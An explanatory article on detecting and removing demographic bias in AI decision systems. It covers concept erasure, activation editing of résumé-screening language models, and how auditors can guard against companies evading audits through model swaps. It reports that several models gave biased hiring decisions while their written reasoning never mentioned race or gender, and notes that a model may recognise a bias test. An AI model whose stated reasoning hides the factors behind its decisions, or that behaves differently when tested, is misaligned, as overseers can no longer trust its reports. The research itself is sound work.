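At each layer, a language model represents every word or word fragment of an application as a vector $h$ of up to several thousand numbers. To locate an attribute in these vectors, an engineer can average them over each of two sets of applications, such as those with names typical of group A and those with names typical of group B, and subtract one average from the other. The difference, $\delta=\mu_A-\mu_B$, is a direction in the vector space, and a vector's position along it gives a rough estimate of the applicant's group.

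A probe trained on activations with known group labels usually gives a better estimate. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, $w\cdot h+b$, while a nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can also use nonlinear combinations of them.

A probe can read an attribute perfectly from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that attribute. Suppose one activation in a loan model, $h_1$, measures the applicant's finances, and another, $h_2$, is +1 for group A and −1 for group B. If the model's score is $10h_1$, group has no effect on it, but if the score is $10h_1+2h_2$, the model relies on group. A probe reads the group from $h_2$ with 100% accuracy in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, an engineer has to change $h_2$, run the rest of the model and see whether the decision changes.

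### What perfect linear erasure requires

Concept erasure changes a model's activations so that a probe can no longer predict an attribute from them. Linear probes are unable to predict it if and only if both groups have the same average activation, a condition that Belrose and colleagues used in *LEACE* (2023).

Training a probe means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimise an average loss $\ell$, a penalty for poor predictions. The standard losses are convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average loss within a group is at least the loss at the group's average score:

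$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w\cdot h+b,\,z)\mid z\big]\;\ge\;\ell(w\cdot\mu_z+b,\,z)$$

Here $z$ is the group and $\mu_z$ is its average activation. If both groups have the same average $\mu$, the right-hand side is the loss of a probe that ignores the activations and always outputs $w\cdot\mu+b$. No linear probe can then beat a constant guess. If the averages differ, a linear probe can beat it. With the groups coded as 0 and 1, and $p$ as the share of people in group 1,

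$$\text{Cov}(h,z)=p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

and a least-squares regression predicts better than a constant whenever this covariance isn't zero.

LEACE equalises the averages while changing the activations as little as possible. For two groups, with $\mu$ as the overall average and $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of the activations, it computes

$$h'=h-\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

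The fraction averages exactly 1 more in one group than in the other, so subtracting the fraction times $\delta$ cancels the difference. The engineer needs group labels to estimate $\delta$, but not to apply the formula to a new applicant.

A nonlinear probe can identify an applicant's group even when the groups have equal average activations. This can happen, for example, when two activations are each +1 or −1 and an applicant belongs to group A if the signs match.

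| Group | Possible activations (equally likely) | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | +1 |
| B | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | −1 |

The averages are equal, so LEACE changes nothing. A linear probe trained in the usual way ends up with zero weights and is right half the time. A hand-drawn line that cuts off the corner at (1, 1) would be right 75% of the time. This is possible because the guarantee covers the probe's loss, not its accuracy. A probe that multiplies the two numbers is always right.

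The next layer of a neural network can do the same by computing $|h_1+h_2|$, which is 2 for group A and 0 for group B. This takes only two ordinary units, so the model could still use the group after perfect linear erasure at one layer.

Earlier studies on real data had found that removal was incomplete. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) describes text classifiers trained against an adversary, a second network that tries to predict a writer's traits from the classifier's activations. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance during training, but a new classifier trained afterwards on the same activations could still predict the traits. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examines word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, after debiasing methods had reduced their gender component. Words with similar gender stereotypes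 were still close together, so a classifier could predict a word's stereotype from its neighbours.

### Editing a model that screens résumés

Incomplete erasure might still be enough to change a model's decisions. Karvonen and Marks tested this on hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They changed the names and pronouns on 111 real IT résumés to signal that the candidate was a Black or white man or woman. Models then decided whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short legal reminder to a long statement about fairness.

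In a simple version of the task, the instructions seemed to work, with four open-weight models showing racial gaps of about 2 percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking the models to reason briefly before answering removed these gaps, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought the gaps back. Gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 points with particular instructions.

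All the gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The pattern remained when Karvonen and Marks deleted every phrase about diversity from the description of Meta. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the gaps may differ in size or direction in models used in late 2026.

Despite the bias, keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no written reasoning that mentioned race or gender as a consideration. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often, and its decision flipped for 63 résumés. For one of these, a military IT specialist's, the model's reasoning treated the candidate's government experience as transferable and recommended an interview when the résumé had a Black woman's name, but counted the same experience against the candidate and recommended rejection when it had a white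 man's name.

The correction is called affine concept editing. At each layer it works as follows:

1. Run the model on short synthetic scenarios that signal different races and genders, and average the activations for each group. For race, call the averages $r_+$ and $r_-$.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each number in the result by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of that activation. Scale the result to length 1 to get the direction $u$.
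3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along this direction: $b=\tfrac12(r_+\cdot u+r_-\cdot u)$.
4. Repeat these steps for gender. While the model processes a résumé, move every activation $v$ to the midpoint along both directions:

$$v'=v-\sum_{d\in\{\text{race, gender}\}}(v\cdot u_d-b_d)\,u_d$$

If activations for one racial group average 3 along the race direction and those for the other average −1, the edit moves every activation to about 1 along that direction. A simpler method moves them to 0, but in early trials this left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

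After the edit, the gaps were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5, including with General Motors' details and the top-10% rule. The edit also worked when a college signalled race. Résumés without names listed membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black university (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black universities, and the edit sharply reduced this gap. This suggests that the models were using the college as a proxy for race, and not only as a signal of prestige or region, because the edit used directions learned from other data about race and gender.

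Three of the models lost little capability. The table shows their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the share of candidates they accepted in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before / after | Accepted before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% / 79.8% | 39.7% / 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% / 75.2% | 79.6% / 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% / 76.2% | 83.1% / 86.7% |
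| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% / 69.5% | 53.5% / 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to bias correction, but that can't explain the last row. Even if the racial gap had been 15 points, the favoured group's acceptance rate would have been only about 61%. The edit must have made Gemma 3 12B more lenient towards both groups. Like anti-bias instructions, it narrowed the gap but also changed the decisions in other ways.

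This is still the best evidence here on whether the model uses prohibited factors, because the researchers changed the activations and measured the effect on decisions. It doesn't show that the edit erased race. Dividing by $\sigma$ changes the direction so that it no longer matches the difference in averages, and removing it generally leaves the averages unequal. For example, with a difference of (1, 1) and standard deviations of (1, 2), a difference of (−0.2, 0.4) remains, which a linear probe could detect. The directions may also contain more than race and gender, because they came from Tamkin and colleagues' synthetic scenarios, where Christian and Mazor found that other wording often varied with the person's demographics.

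The edit has only been tested on open-weight models, with two races and two genders. Karvonen and Marks describe an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan that roughly halved racial bias in two smaller models but worked poorly when the prompt format changed. A lender should therefore test an edit on its own prompts before relying on it.

### Erasure against nonlinear probes

Nonlinear probes can still tell two groups apart unless the groups' activations have the same distribution, not just the same average. Researchers often test methods for achieving this on Bias in Bios, a set of about 400,000 online biographies labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 occupations. A language model such as BERT turns each biography into a vector. Researchers then try to hide gender while keeping the vector useful for predicting occupation.

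*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) presents LEOPARD, a method that looks for dimensions along which men and women have similar distributions and discards the rest. The user chooses how many of the 768 dimensions to keep. LEOPARD works better when LEACE first removes the difference between the two groups' averages.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, train a series of small networks to transform the vectors gradually. They use HSIC, a measure of dependence that, with suitable settings, is zero only if two variables are independent. With $Z$ as the transformed vector, $S$ as gender and $Y$ as occupation, the basic aim is to minimise

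$$\text{HSIC}(Z,S)-\text{HSIC}(Z,Y)$$

The first term removes gender and the second preserves information about occupation. If occupation labels aren't available, Obliviator tries to preserve information about the original vector instead.

In October 2026, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, replaced the second term with reconstruction. An encoder $e$ turns the vector $x$ into an erased version, and a decoder $d$ has to rebuild $x$ from this version and the gender label $c$. Training minimises

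$$\|x-d(e(x),c)\|^2+\lambda\,\text{HSIC}(e(x),c)$$

on average. The decoder already has the gender label, so the encoder can leave gender out without making reconstruction worse. Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the erased vector is independent of gender, no other erased version can retain more information about the original. The proof doesn't show that training reaches this ideal, and it assumes that everything else in the vector is independent of gender.

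The table gives results for BERT. Always guessing the more common gender would be right about 54% of the time.

| Method | Gender probe | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without occupation labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with occupation labels | about 56% | about 61% |
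| Encoder and decoder of Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

The first three rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger and the rest from Simai and colleagues. The two groups used different probes, so small differences between their results mean little. But the newest method clearly outperformed Obliviator in the same tests. With vectors from a larger model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B, it kept occupation accuracy at 76%, while the gender probe's accuracy was about 57%.

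The loss of accuracy also depends on how closely the attribute is tied to the task. Akbari and colleagues erased race, inferred from dialect, from vectors used to classify tweets as happy or sad. When both dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, reducing the race probe's accuracy to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of happy tweets but only 20% of sad ones were in African-American English, the same level of erasure lowered sentiment accuracy from 72.4% to 57.8%.

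A probe that performs at chance may be too weak to detect the attribute. In one experiment by Akbari and colleagues, neural-network probes performed at chance, while a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, predicted the attribute from the same vectors with about 80% accuracy. After the researchers compressed the vectors, the neural networks did about as well, so the original vectors had contained the information. The researchers therefore train ten probes of two kinds and report the highest accuracy.

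Examining decisions can also uncover information that a probe misses. With LEOPARD at 50 dimensions, the gender probe performed within a percentage point of chance, but a classifier still predicted different occupations for men and women at different rates. The absolute differences in those rates added up to 0.29 over the 28 occupations. In a sample with equal numbers of men and women, someone could use the predicted occupation to guess a person's gender correctly about 57% of the time.

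### How erasure can create reliance

These three methods are meant to make the activations independent of the attribute. If they succeed completely, any decision based only on those activations will have a demographic parity gap of zero, even if the original gap came entirely from legitimate factors.

Suppose a loan model has two activations: the applicant's finances, which average 70 in group A and 60 in group B with the same spread, and a group marker of +1 for A and −1 for B. The model approves anyone with finances of 65 or more and ignores the marker. To erase the group, it isn't enough to delete the marker, because finances also carry information about it. LEACE deletes the marker and replaces finances with

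$$\text{finances}-5\times\text{marker}$$

Both groups now average 65. But the new model lowers a financial score of 64 to 59 for an applicant in group A and raises it to 69 for an applicant in group B. With the same cut-off, only the applicant in group B gets the loan. The new model therefore fails a swap test on the marker, which the original model would have passed.

If the lender considers finances legitimate, it needs only the weaker condition that an applicant's group makes no further difference once finances are known. None of the three methods is designed to achieve this. A partial solution is to estimate the direction from pairs of applications that differ only in the signal of the protected attribute, so that differences in finances cancel out. The lender could then edit only that direction, as Karvonen and Marks do, and use a swap test to check whether decisions still depend on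 the signal.

Simai and colleagues warn that erasure doesn't guarantee fairness, because an attribute can be entangled with information the task requires. An auditor could still use their decoder for testing. Given the other group's label, the decoder produces the activation the model might have had for a member of that group. The auditor could feed this activation to the rest of the model and check whether the decision changes. But if finances differ between groups, the decoder may also change the financial information in the activation, so a changed decision wouldn't prove that the group itself mattered.

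### Working without group labels

Most erasure methods need examples labelled by group, which a lender may not have. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replace the labels with people's descriptions of themselves. They tested this on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, using a model that reads an answer and predicts whether other users will find it helpful. Their method removes the 50 directions in the model's activations that vary most closely with the profile text of the answer's author.

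On the programming site Stack Overflow, this method cut the disparity between authors from different countries from 11.5 points to 2.0. Using country labels cut it to 3.4, and removing 50 random directions cut it only to 10.8, so the improvement depended on which information was removed. Accuracy fell from 67.4% to 65.1%. But the method raised the gender disparity on the same site from 0.3 points to 1.5. A lender that used applicants' free text in this way might also remove legitimate information about jobs or income, because the method can't separate it from protected attributes.

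A different approach starts from the model's mistakes. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, apply it to image classifiers, using correct answers but no labels for the suspected bias. They split a layer's activations into about ten concepts, such as a patch of sea or a bird's feathers. For each misclassified image, they calculate the small change in activations that would most reduce the error:

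$$a'=a-d\,\nabla_a L$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $d$ is the step size. If a classifier mistakes a landbird for a waterbird because of a sea background, the correction should switch the sea concept off. If it misses a waterbird photographed on land, the correction should switch the sea concept on. A concept's bias score is the average of how often corrections switch it off in the first kind of error and how often they switch it on in the second.

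In the bird images, high-scoring concepts matched the background. In photographs of celebrities, a classifier for blond hair had learned from data in which hair colour was correlated with gender, but its high-scoring concepts matched gender only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.16. Suppressing the highest-scoring concepts still improved accuracy for the worst-served group by up to 10.4 points in the celebrity photographs and up to 17.9 points in the bird images.

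The method finds concepts that contribute to errors, but an auditor still has to work out what they represent. It also needs correct answers, and a lender doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it could apply the method only to loans it wrongly approved.

### Training for counterfactual invariance

Developers can also train a model to respond equally well to prompts that differ only in a protected attribute, as Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) did at Meta in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They first found that standard reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly, improved answers overall but widened differences in quality between demographic groups.

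One cause is the reward model, which scored the same response higher when the prompt described a white or male user. The training algorithm only compares responses to the same prompt, so it never checks whether users from different groups receive equally good answers.

Their solution uses about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, each labelled by whether the difference should affect the answer. Where it shouldn't, training penalises a gap in average reward. Let $x$ be the woman's version of a prompt and $y$ an answer to it, and let $x'$ and $y'$ be the man's version and its answer. The function $\tau$ rewrites an answer so that it refers to a person of the other gender. The new penalty is

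$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')]-\mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

where $r$ is the reward. The first term scores both sets of answers as if a woman had asked, and the second as if a man had. A reward model that adds a fixed bonus to every answer for men therefore can't create a false gap. Demir and colleagues report that their methods reduced differences between groups without lowering overall quality, and that the models still adapted when demographic details were relevant.

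Equal rewards don't guarantee equal decisions, though. Suppose a reward model gives a clear, polite refusal the same score as a clear, polite approval. A lending model could then refuse women and approve men with identical finances, and the penalty would be zero. For lending, a developer should include the decision itself in the objective and then run swap tests on applications not used in training. Unlike erasure, this kind of training changes how the model responds without necessarily removing the attribute from its activations, so the training may have worked even if a probe still finds the attribute.

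### Associations that behavioural tests miss

A model can also pass a behavioural test while its activations link a protected attribute to competence. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied this in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They computed an expertise direction by subtracting the average activations for sentences in which users described themselves as novices from the average for sentences in which users described themselves as experts. They added phrases such as "I'm a woman" to work-related questions and measured how far the activations moved along this direction.

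The position varied with demographic details that should have been irrelevant. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, it was higher for white and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users. Fuentes and Mueller used the reading level of the answers as their behavioural test, and it hardly varied with race or gender. They conclude that behavioural tests underestimate the associations a model has learned. The evidence on race and gender isn't entirely clear, because the caption to the main results reports no significant differences on either attribute and doesn't specify the measure. Reading level is also a crude test, since two answers can be equally complex and still give different advice.

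Fuentes and Mueller tested whether the direction could affect decisions by pushing activations along it in a hiring task adapted from Karvonen and Marks. Pushing towards "expert" raised Gemma 2 2B's hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing towards "novice" lowered it to 24.8%. In Llama 3 8B, the novice push lowered the rate from 95.3% to 41.2%. The direction can influence hiring, but these results don't show that the associations change hiring decisions in ordinary use, because an artificial push may be much stronger than the shift that a name or a phrase like "I'm a woman" produces.

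Still, an association with no effect in one setting may matter in another. The models Karvonen and Marks tested seemed unbiased until the prompt included details about a company. In an exploratory analysis, they looked for internal features that influenced the yes-or-no answer in the simple test. The more of these features related to race or gender, the more biased the model tended to be in the realistic test with company details. They tested only a few models and could have run the analysis in many ways, so they draw no firm conclusion. If the pattern holds, auditors could use it as an early warning of bias, which would be especially useful when a model may recognise a bias test.

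An auditor who finds such an association can test its effect with a shift of realistic size. The auditor measures how far swapping a name moves the activations along the suspect direction, adds the same shift to the activations for unchanged applications, and counts how many decisions flip.

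## What can an audit guarantee about the model that is later used?

The tests described so far, from swapping a name to editing activations, cover only the model the auditor examined. The lender may use a different model for later applicants, even if nobody means to deceive the auditor. An audit constrains a model's behaviour only on the audit set, the finite collection of cases the auditor checks.

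Some companies may also want to deceive the auditor. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) reviews research showing that a company can make audits and explanations look clean while still treating people unfairly. The paper also mentions two disputes involving Meta. Scientists found inconsistencies in data Meta had shared with them, and critics of a later joint study found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before the study than during it. An auditor has to allow for such differences, whatever their cause.

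### How far the gap can grow after an audit

*Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) calculates how unfair a model can become without contradicting its audit. In its setting, the auditor chooses up to $B$ people from a fixed dataset and records the model's decisions about them. The company may then use any model that makes the same decisions about those people, and tries to make the demographic parity gap as wide as possible.

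To widen the gap, the company has to approve people it used to deny in the group that is already ahead, or deny people it used to approve in the other group. Let $N$ be the first group's denials plus the second group's approvals. The auditor's best response is to spend every check on these people, which still leaves at least $N-B$ decisions that the company can change. If $s_{\max}$ is the size of the larger group, the gap can therefore grow by at least

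$$\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}}$$

or by zero if $B$ is larger than $N$.

Suppose two groups have 500 applicants each, and the audited model approves 300 people from group A and 200 from group B, a gap of 0.2. Group A has 200 denials and group B has 200 approvals, so $N$ is 400. After 100 checks, the gap can still grow by (400 − 100)/500 = 0.6, to 0.8. For example, if the auditor checked 100 of group A's denials, the company could approve everyone else in group A and nobody in group B.

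This assumes that the auditor chooses the most useful people to check. A random sample of 100 would include only about 40 of the 400, and the gap could reach about 0.92. If the auditor also wants the audit set to be representative, with 50 people from each group and a gap within 5 points of the true one, the later gap could reach at least 0.875, by another of the paper's formulas.

The main bound is exact for groups of the same size only if group A must keep the higher approval rate, although Verma and colleagues describe it as exact whenever the groups are the same size. If the auditor spends all 100 checks on group A's denials and group B's approvals, the company can reject everyone in group A and approve everyone in group B. Those decisions agree with the audit and produce a gap of 1.0 in group B's favor. If either group can have the higher rate, the auditor does best by splitting the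 checks evenly between the two directions, which leaves a possible gap of 0.9. Keeping the gap at 0.2 or less in both directions would take 800 checks on 1,000 people.

The possible gap is larger for a system that handles many applicants. With a million applicants in the same proportions, it could exceed 0.999 after 100 checks.

### Why real models have less room to change

The most important assumption behind these figures is that the company's model can fit any set of labels. The company could then make the audited decisions correctly and choose every other decision freely. Very large neural networks can come close to this because they can memorise arbitrary labels. A logistic regression can't, because it has only one weight for each input, and once its decisions on a varied set of people are fixed, those weights can change only slightly.

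Verma and colleagues measured the gap on student grades, German credit records and the COMPAS data. For each audit set, they searched for the most biased logistic regression that gave the same answers on that set, and on the student data they also did this for a small neural network. The gaps were consistently smaller than the theoretical bound. For logistic regression on the COMPAS data, the gap was very small after about 50 checks. Larger audits narrowed the gap for both kinds of model but did not close it. A language model is far more flexible than either, so its worst case may be closer to the bound.

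The theory also assumes that the company wants a wide gap between groups, which is an odd aim for a lender. A lender gains nothing from the gap itself, and a model that approves nearly everyone in one group and nobody in the other would lose money. The bound is best read as a limit on what the auditor can promise rather than a prediction of what a typical company will do.

### Keeping some of the evidence private

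An auditor is in a stronger position if they have information that the company doesn't. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study an auditor who holds a private set of cases with known correct answers. The auditor submits the cases, measures the gap between groups, and counts the wrong answers. A company that alters its answers to close a gap will often make some of them wrong, so an unusually high error rate is a warning.

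Suppose the auditor has 1,000 such cases, half from each group, and the company's real model gets 12% of them wrong and has an 18-point gap. Each changed answer moves the gap by 0.2 points, so closing it takes at least 90 changes. If all 90 answers were right before they were changed, the error rate rises to 21%, and an auditor who tolerates 15% would notice.

The auditor has to keep the test cases secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if a company knows what the auditor expects, it can always give answers that seem both fair and honest, provided such answers exist. A public benchmark is therefore a poor choice for an audit.

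Even secret cases may not help. The chance of detection depends on how far the auditor's correct answers are from the nearest set of answers with no gap, so it is zero if the correct answers have no gap. This would be true in the invented lender's original case, where the groups have equal finances and repay at the same rate. Answers without the postcode penalty would match the auditor's data better than the lender's real decisions do, so the auditor would have no reason to be suspicious. A real auditor of loans also has no correct answers for applicants whom lenders refused.

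In simulated audits, a company could often hide a gap of 10 to 20 points. The researchers used photographs of celebrities and US census records, from which models predicted whether a person had a job. When they increased the audit set from 100 to 5,000 cases, the gap that a company could hide fell to zero for smile recognition, a task on which good models make few mistakes. In the other three settings, a company could hide some of the gap even in large audits. The simulations are pessimistic in one respect, because they assume that the company can recognise every audit query.

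### Access to weights and training records

An auditor with a copy of the model's weights needs only computing time to run the model on a million cases, so the number of checks no longer limits what the auditor can learn about that version. The auditor can also search a simple model's code for proxies, or edit a language model's activations and see whether its decisions change.

Auditors can learn things from training records that they can't learn from the weights. In the invented lender's case, the records would show that the postcode penalty came from loan officers' past decisions, when the developers last retrained the model, and whether they chose it from a hundred candidates because its gap looked small.

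Companies rarely give outsiders such access. One exception is the hiring vendor pymetrics, which scores job applicants on how they play a set of online games. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022, under an agreement that gave pymetrics no power to edit or veto the research. They also had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, each of whom passed at least 52. But in the real records, 4% of people who applied for ten positions were recommended for none, which is more than chance would produce. Outsiders could not have made this comparison without the company's cooperation.

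The researchers still depended on pymetrics to run the right models. An auditor who receives a file of weights has a similar problem, because the file may not contain the model that makes the live decisions.

### Committing to one model

A cryptographic commitment can tie the company to a particular model. The company combines the weights $W$ with a secret random number $r$ and publishes the result:

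$$c=\text{commit}(W,r)$$

The published value reveals nothing about the weights, and the company can't later find a different model that matches it. If the company shows $W$ and $r$ to an auditor, the auditor can repeat the calculation and confirm that it gives $c$.

If the company publishes $c$ before the auditor chooses the audit set, it can't adapt the committed model to those cases. The commitment should also cover the cut-off, the data-preparation software and, for a language model, the prompt. Karvonen and Marks found that details about the employer in the prompt can widen a racial gap with no change to the weights.

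A commitment doesn't force the company to use the committed model, so someone has to check live decisions. An auditor can draw random cases after the company has decided them, run the committed model on the same inputs, and look for differences. In the example where the gap grew from 0.2 to 0.8, the company changed 300 of 1,000 decisions. Ten random checks would have about a 97% chance of including at least one of these. A smaller change is harder to find. Widening the gap from 0.2 to 0.25 takes only 25 changed decisions, and the auditor would need about 119 checks for a 95% chance of finding one.

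These numbers are low because the company doesn't know in advance which decisions the auditor will check. They also hold only if the same input always gives the same output. For a language model, a single mismatch proves nothing unless the company records the random numbers used to generate each answer. The auditor also needs the true inputs and the decisions applicants received, and should get some of them from applicants instead of the company's log.

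A runtime monitor could raise an alarm if approval rates shifted, but it couldn't establish which model made the decisions. A commitment lets the auditor tell whether the shift came from a new model or new applicants, but every legitimate update then needs a new commitment and a new audit.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of fairness

A company that refuses to show its model's weights to anyone can still use a zero-knowledge proof to convince others that a statement about the model's fairness is true. This kind of proof establishes a statement about secret data without revealing the data.

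Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, built a system that proves an upper limit on the gap between two groups. The proof doesn't use individual applicants. It uses the committed weights and two summary statistics for each input: the difference between the groups' averages, $\delta_x$, and the furthest that anyone is from their own group's average, $\Delta_x$. For a logistic regression with weights $w$, the limit is

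$$|\text{gap}|\le\tfrac14\,|w\cdot\delta_x|+\tfrac12\,|w|\cdot\Delta_x$$

The fraction $\tfrac14$ is the steepest slope of the curve that turns a weighted sum into a probability. For a neural network, the system applies a similar formula layer by layer.

The limit can be much larger than the true gap. Suppose a model uses only postcode, coded as 0 for North and 1 for South, with a weight of −1. In the invented lender's data, 20% of group A and 80% of group B live in South, so the groups' averages differ by 0.6 and nobody is more than 0.8 from their group's average. The limit is 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55, although the true gap can't exceed 0.15. If half of each group lived in South, the true gap would be zero and the limit would still be 0.25. Zhang, Dong and colleagues report that their limits closely follow the measured fairness of the models they tested. The limits are therefore useful for comparing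 models, but a model with a high limit isn't necessarily unfair.

The limit also applies to the model's average output probability, not to its approval rate. If a model gave everyone in group A a probability of 0.51 and everyone in group B 0.49, the gap in averages would be 0.02. A cut-off of 0.5 would then approve everyone in one group and no one in the other, an approval gap of 1.0.

Working from summary statistics is faster than other methods, which have to prove that the model produced each of many outputs correctly. The table gives the performance figures that Zhang, Dong and colleagues report for their own system and for earlier ones.

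| What the proof covers | Parameters in the model | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar treatment of similar people | 130 | Several minutes |
| Gap between groups, from about 7,600 proved outputs | 62,000 | About 343,000 seconds (4 days), estimated |
| Limit on the gap, from summary statistics (FairZK) | 47 million | 343 seconds |
| One output of a language model, with no claim about fairness | 13 billion | 15 minutes |

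At 15 minutes per output, proving the results of a swap test with 2,000 pairs (4,000 outputs) would take about 42 days. Proving every decision of a lender that handles 100 applications a day would take 25 hours of computing per day. FairZK itself covers logistic regression and fully connected networks, so a lender couldn't apply it directly to a language model.

*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) presents OATH, a system in which the company commits to a model and a calibration dataset, adjusts the model to meet a fairness condition on that dataset, and proves that it made the adjustment correctly. The certificate describes decisions on actual cases instead of giving a loose limit, but it covers only the cases in that dataset, so anyone relying on it has to know where those cases came from.

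FairZK's limit likewise holds only if the statistics describe the people who apply. Zhang, Dong and colleagues suggest census figures, but a lender's applicants may differ from the general population, and the mix of applicants can change over time. Alternatively, a third party can calculate the statistics from a private dataset and prove that the calculation is correct. The company then can't fit its model to the test data, which is also why an auditor's cases are kept secret.

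The fairness proof doesn't establish that the committed model makes each later decision. Zhang, Dong and colleagues leave that to a separate check by the customer. The proof also doesn't show that the inputs were accurate or that staff followed the output. It concerns gaps between groups rather than reliance on prohibited factors, so the postcode penalty could remain even if the proof showed a zero gap.

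### What New York's audit law requires

Existing legal duties are much weaker than these methods. New York City's Local Law 144 dates from 2021 and took effect in July 2023. It covers automated tools that employers use to screen candidates or decide on promotions. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the country.

New York City's AI hiring law has three main requirements, according to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An independent auditor must examine the tool every year and compare selection rates or scores by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. None of these requires the employer to show that the audited version is still in use. If a vendor replaced its model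 a month after the audit, the published figures could describe the old model for most of a year. The law also sets no pass mark, although other discrimination laws still apply.

An audit that pools data from several employers can miss a disparity even when the model stays the same. The city's guidance includes an example in which a vendor pools data this way. In the pymetrics records, which predate the law's enforcement, pooling gave recommendation rates of 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants, a ratio of 90%, well above the four-fifths threshold. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions had a statistically significant ratio below 80% for Black applicants. About 26% of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. The true extent may be greater, because most applicants didn't report their race and the analysis left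 out positions with too little data.

Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. In a study that the company funded, outside researchers found that seven of its models had been constrained during training to avoid disparities. Those seven may not include any of the models that later produced disparities, but the records show that precautions in training don't always prevent disparities in use.

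A tool is also only one stage of hiring. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) follows candidates through several stages at a public employment agency, because the results for a whole process can differ from those for one algorithm. An audit under Local Law 144 could find that a tool recommends women and men at equal rates, but miss a recruiter who rejects recommended women more often than recommended men.

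Many employers may never commission an audit, because the law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that treats a score as one factor among several can decide that the law doesn't apply. Bommasani and colleagues cite research that attributes the law's limited effect to this discretion.

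Enforcement has also been poor. The New York State Comptroller examined enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department hadn't followed its own review workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

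In Mayuga (2025), *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, the department's commissioner at the time had told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and had received few complaints. The low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply, because candidates rarely know how a tool scored other people, and 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about such tools never reached the department.

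WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that the department has since gained a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a focus on algorithmic decisions under a new commissioner. More staff should help the city find missing or faulty audits. In its reply to the Comptroller, the department also agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. But a demonstration, like an audit, shows how a tool behaves on one day. The city would learn more about later decisions if it required employers to publish a commitment to the audited model and allowed inspectors to rerun a random sample of real applications.

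## Does a clean test result show that the bias is gone?

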